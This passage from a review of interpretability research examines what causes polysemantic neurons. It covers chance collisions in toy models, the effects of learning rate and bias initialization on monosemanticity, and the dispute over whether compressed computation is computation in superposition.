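The network has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1. The network encodes feature i as a vector of weights wᵢ and uses the same weights, followed by a ReLU, to reconstruct the input. For each feature, training minimizes

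(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights in wᵢ),

where the middle sum covers all the other features. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalizes interference, and the third favors using few neurons. The number λ sets the strength of the third term.

At the start of training, each feature has small random weights on all the neurons. The reconstruction loss pushes each weight away from zero at a rate proportional to the weight's size, while the penalty pulls it back at a constant rate. Ignoring interference and constant factors, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²). This threshold rises as the length of the feature's weight vector wᵢ approaches one, so weights shrink to zero until only one remains. The neuron with the largest starting weight usually ends up representing the feature.

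Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature interferes with the readout of the other, which pushes one or both of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and nothing pushes the features apart. About half of the collisions are of this harmless kind. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

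n² / 4m.

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. In experiments across this range of widths, the counts agreed fairly well with the formula. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

Adding width therefore also reduces incidental polysemanticity, but more slowly. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, the mixing should end at 256 neurons. If chance collisions were the cause, it should halve each time the width doubles. Comparing two widths might not distinguish these patterns.

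Changing the sparsity might not separate superposition from chance collisions either. A commenter on the report argued that the result depends on features never appearing together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall greatly, perhaps to zero, if they did. According to the reply, this assumption matters but is fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. If the commenter is right, denser features would make both chance collisions and superposition less likely.

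Existing collisions might be harder to undo. Suppose two features share a neuron with opposite signs, and one starts to move toward an unused neuron. The penalty on weights rises in proportion to the size of the move, but the errors on inputs with both features fall only in proportion to the square of that size. A small move therefore increases the loss, so training could leave both features on the same neuron even if they sometimes appear together.

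In this network, only the regularization penalty distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, so removing it could increase the number of polysemantic neurons even though it also removes a cause of chance collisions. A researcher would also need to measure the overlaps between feature directions to interpret the result.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) identifies neural noise as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. Experiments that vary the noise should also measure polysemanticity and superposition separately, since the earlier dropout experiments suggest that one can rise while the other falls.

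*Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes a way to separate two features without retraining the whole network. One would copy the neuron they share, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train for a few more steps. Ideally, each copy would take over one feature. This could be a useful repair, but it wouldn't show what caused the mixing, because the extra neuron would also help if the network had too few neurons. A fairer test would use an idle neuron for the second copy, keeping the width the same.

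### Monosemantic networks with the same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that training can reach solutions with the same loss but very different amounts of feature mixing. They generated 512 sparse features, with about eight active at a time, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network, usually with 1,024 hidden neurons, to recover the features. To test the neurons, they activated one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

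Changing only the learning rate strongly affected how many neurons were monosemantic. At the highest rate shown, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The final losses were the same, so networks could perform equally well without this mixing.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which presumably helped them ignore interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1 and let them shrink toward zero over the first half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at all the learning rates they tried, with a similar loss. The method was less reliable when the network had to compute absolute values instead of recovering the features. On that task, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

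A change in initialization can reduce mixing even in a layer with too few neurons for all its features, so such a reduction does not by itself show that the mixing was accidental. With 16 to 128 neurons for the 512 features, negative starting biases made the networks more monosemantic with no visible increase in loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, the loss was slightly higher, and with more than 512 it was slightly lower.

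Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, as the shortage account predicts, but even the most monosemantic networks had a small group of highly polysemantic neurons. There were 33 of these neurons with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that the group mainly computes a linear function that adjusts the confidence of the network's output. The neurons are polysemantic because this function uses many features at once, so polysemanticity that remains in a wide layer is not necessarily an accident of training.

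The networks became more polysemantic as features became denser, the opposite of the simple prediction. They were most monosemantic when each feature was active on about 3% of inputs, and had almost no monosemantic neurons when an average of 128 features were active.

The networks of Elhage and colleagues did the compression themselves, learning which features to store and sometimes dropping some when interference became too harmful. In the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, the fixed matrix had already mixed all 512 features before they reached the network. Denser features made this mixture harder to undo, and the networks switched to a more polysemantic method. The MLP layers of a language model read from a residual stream that may already contain overlapping features, so making features denser could have either effect there.

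The networks were also less monosemantic when features were extremely sparse, partly because of the training schedule. Rare features take longer to learn, and the negative biases had mostly disappeared before the networks learned these features. Letting the biases shrink more slowly produced more monosemantic neurons.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Changing the task overturned one prominent diagnosis of computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

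In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs. For each input x, between −1 and 1, the target output was x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix embedded the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried the embedded inputs past the neurons to the output. The neurons therefore seemed to be needed only to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

The naive solution computes 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignores the rest. When an ignored input is active, the average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more than 50 functions.

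Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had a second job. The 100 embedding directions were not exactly orthogonal, so the residual connection returned each input with small contributions from the others, typically about 3% of their values. The neurons had to cancel these contributions. If x is the list of all 100 inputs, their actual target was

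y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections. Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target and reproduced the original results. They then varied M:

- **No mixing.** With M set to zero, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.
- **Random mixing.** With a random M, the network beat the naive loss. Its loss fell as the typical size of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose again.
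- **Mixing removed after training.** When they took a network trained with M and trained it further without M, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. The mixing term had therefore done more than help training find a good way to compute the ReLUs.

Changing the sparsity would not have exposed the mistake. With the mixing term present, networks trained on sparse inputs used combinations of neurons for all 100 functions, while networks trained on dense inputs tended to give half of the functions one neuron each and largely ignore the rest. This difference is expected from superposition, but the sparse networks' advantage still depended on M.

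The limit on linear decoders from the section on counting features explains why the advantage had to vanish. The network's output is a linear function of its 50 neuron activations, and the 100 ReLU targets are independent and have equal variance. The R² values of the outputs can therefore add up to at most 50. The naive solution nearly reaches this limit, with an R² of 1 for half the functions and about 0 for the others, so no shared code could have a much lower squared error on the clean task.

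Adding Mx makes the targets correlated, which can let 50 dimensions capture more than half of their variance. Consistent with this, the neurons' weights lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace linked to the largest eigenvalues of M. But the mechanism is not fully understood. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from M that also beat the naive loss, but it did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs, with no reported seeds or error bars.

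### Shared codes on the clean task

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the clean task but changed the training loss. They removed the residual connection, so that M was zero, and made each of the 100 inputs active 2% of the time. The network again learned half of the functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the average fourth power of the error.

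The standard deviation of the features' errors, divided by their mean, measures how evenly the error was spread. This ratio is about 1 if half of the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

With the fourth power, each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. To test whether these groups of neurons identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another. The largest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested.

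They also rebuilt the network using only the list of neurons for each feature and three fitted numbers that set the connection strengths. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the original, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. An artificial code with five neurons per feature and small overlaps did equally well, at 1.12 times, so the exact assignment of features to neurons seems to matter little.

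A higher exponent favors sharing because it penalizes many small errors less than one large error. An error of 1 on one output adds 1 to the loss whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. A hundred errors of 0.1 also add a total of 1 when squared, but only 0.01 when raised to the fourth power.

The limit on R² still applies to the shared code. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that the network reads the features out linearly, so the R² values of its 100 outputs average at most 0.5. The network makes small errors on many outputs instead of large errors on half of the functions. Whether this counts as computing 100 functions depends on whether the small errors matter, or whether a later step could remove them with a threshold.

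The published comparison measures each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive, so it leaves out false responses from inactive features. The outputs of active features were also too small, at about 81% of their correct values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because shrinking the outputs also shrinks the false responses.

The evidence for a shared code is strong in this network, which had one hidden layer and artificial inputs. Larger versions with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread their errors evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether these versions used the same kind of code. Shi and colleagues note that the three studies in the dispute share a senior author, so a replication by another group would be useful.

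The experiment also shows that a shortage of neurons does not by itself make neurons polysemantic. Width, sparsity and the number of functions were the same for every exponent. Networks trained with squared error learned only half of the functions, while in networks trained with higher exponents, the functions shared neurons.

### Applying these tests to larger networks

Widening a layer may have little effect on superposition if the network uses the new dimensions to learn more features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, as long as many more features were available. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features and a layer of 2,000 represents 10,000, both average five features per neuron. Superposition should decrease only once the layer has a dimension for nearly every useful feature. Researchers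 know when a toy model reaches that width, but nobody knows how many features would be useful to a language model.

Retraining with a different width, sparsity or task produces a different network. If its neurons are less polysemantic, the change affected what training produced, but this does not explain why a particular neuron in the original network responded to dice and poetry. Researchers need several runs at each width, since the learning rate alone had a large effect in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues. They should also compare the losses and the number of features represented, because a network can become less polysemantic by ignoring some of its inputs.

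Retraining the largest language models for such a test would rarely be practical. Comparing published models of different widths does not isolate the effect of width, because wider models also tend to be deeper, as in the scaling study by Liu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

Varying only one layer, as the adversarial study did in vision transformers, would take less compute. A similar experiment in a small language model could vary the width of one MLP hidden layer and keep the rest of the architecture and the training data fixed. Training on text with a limited vocabulary and grammar would make it easier to estimate how many features the layer needs. Other layers could still take over some of the computation, so the researcher would have to measure mixing in those layers too.
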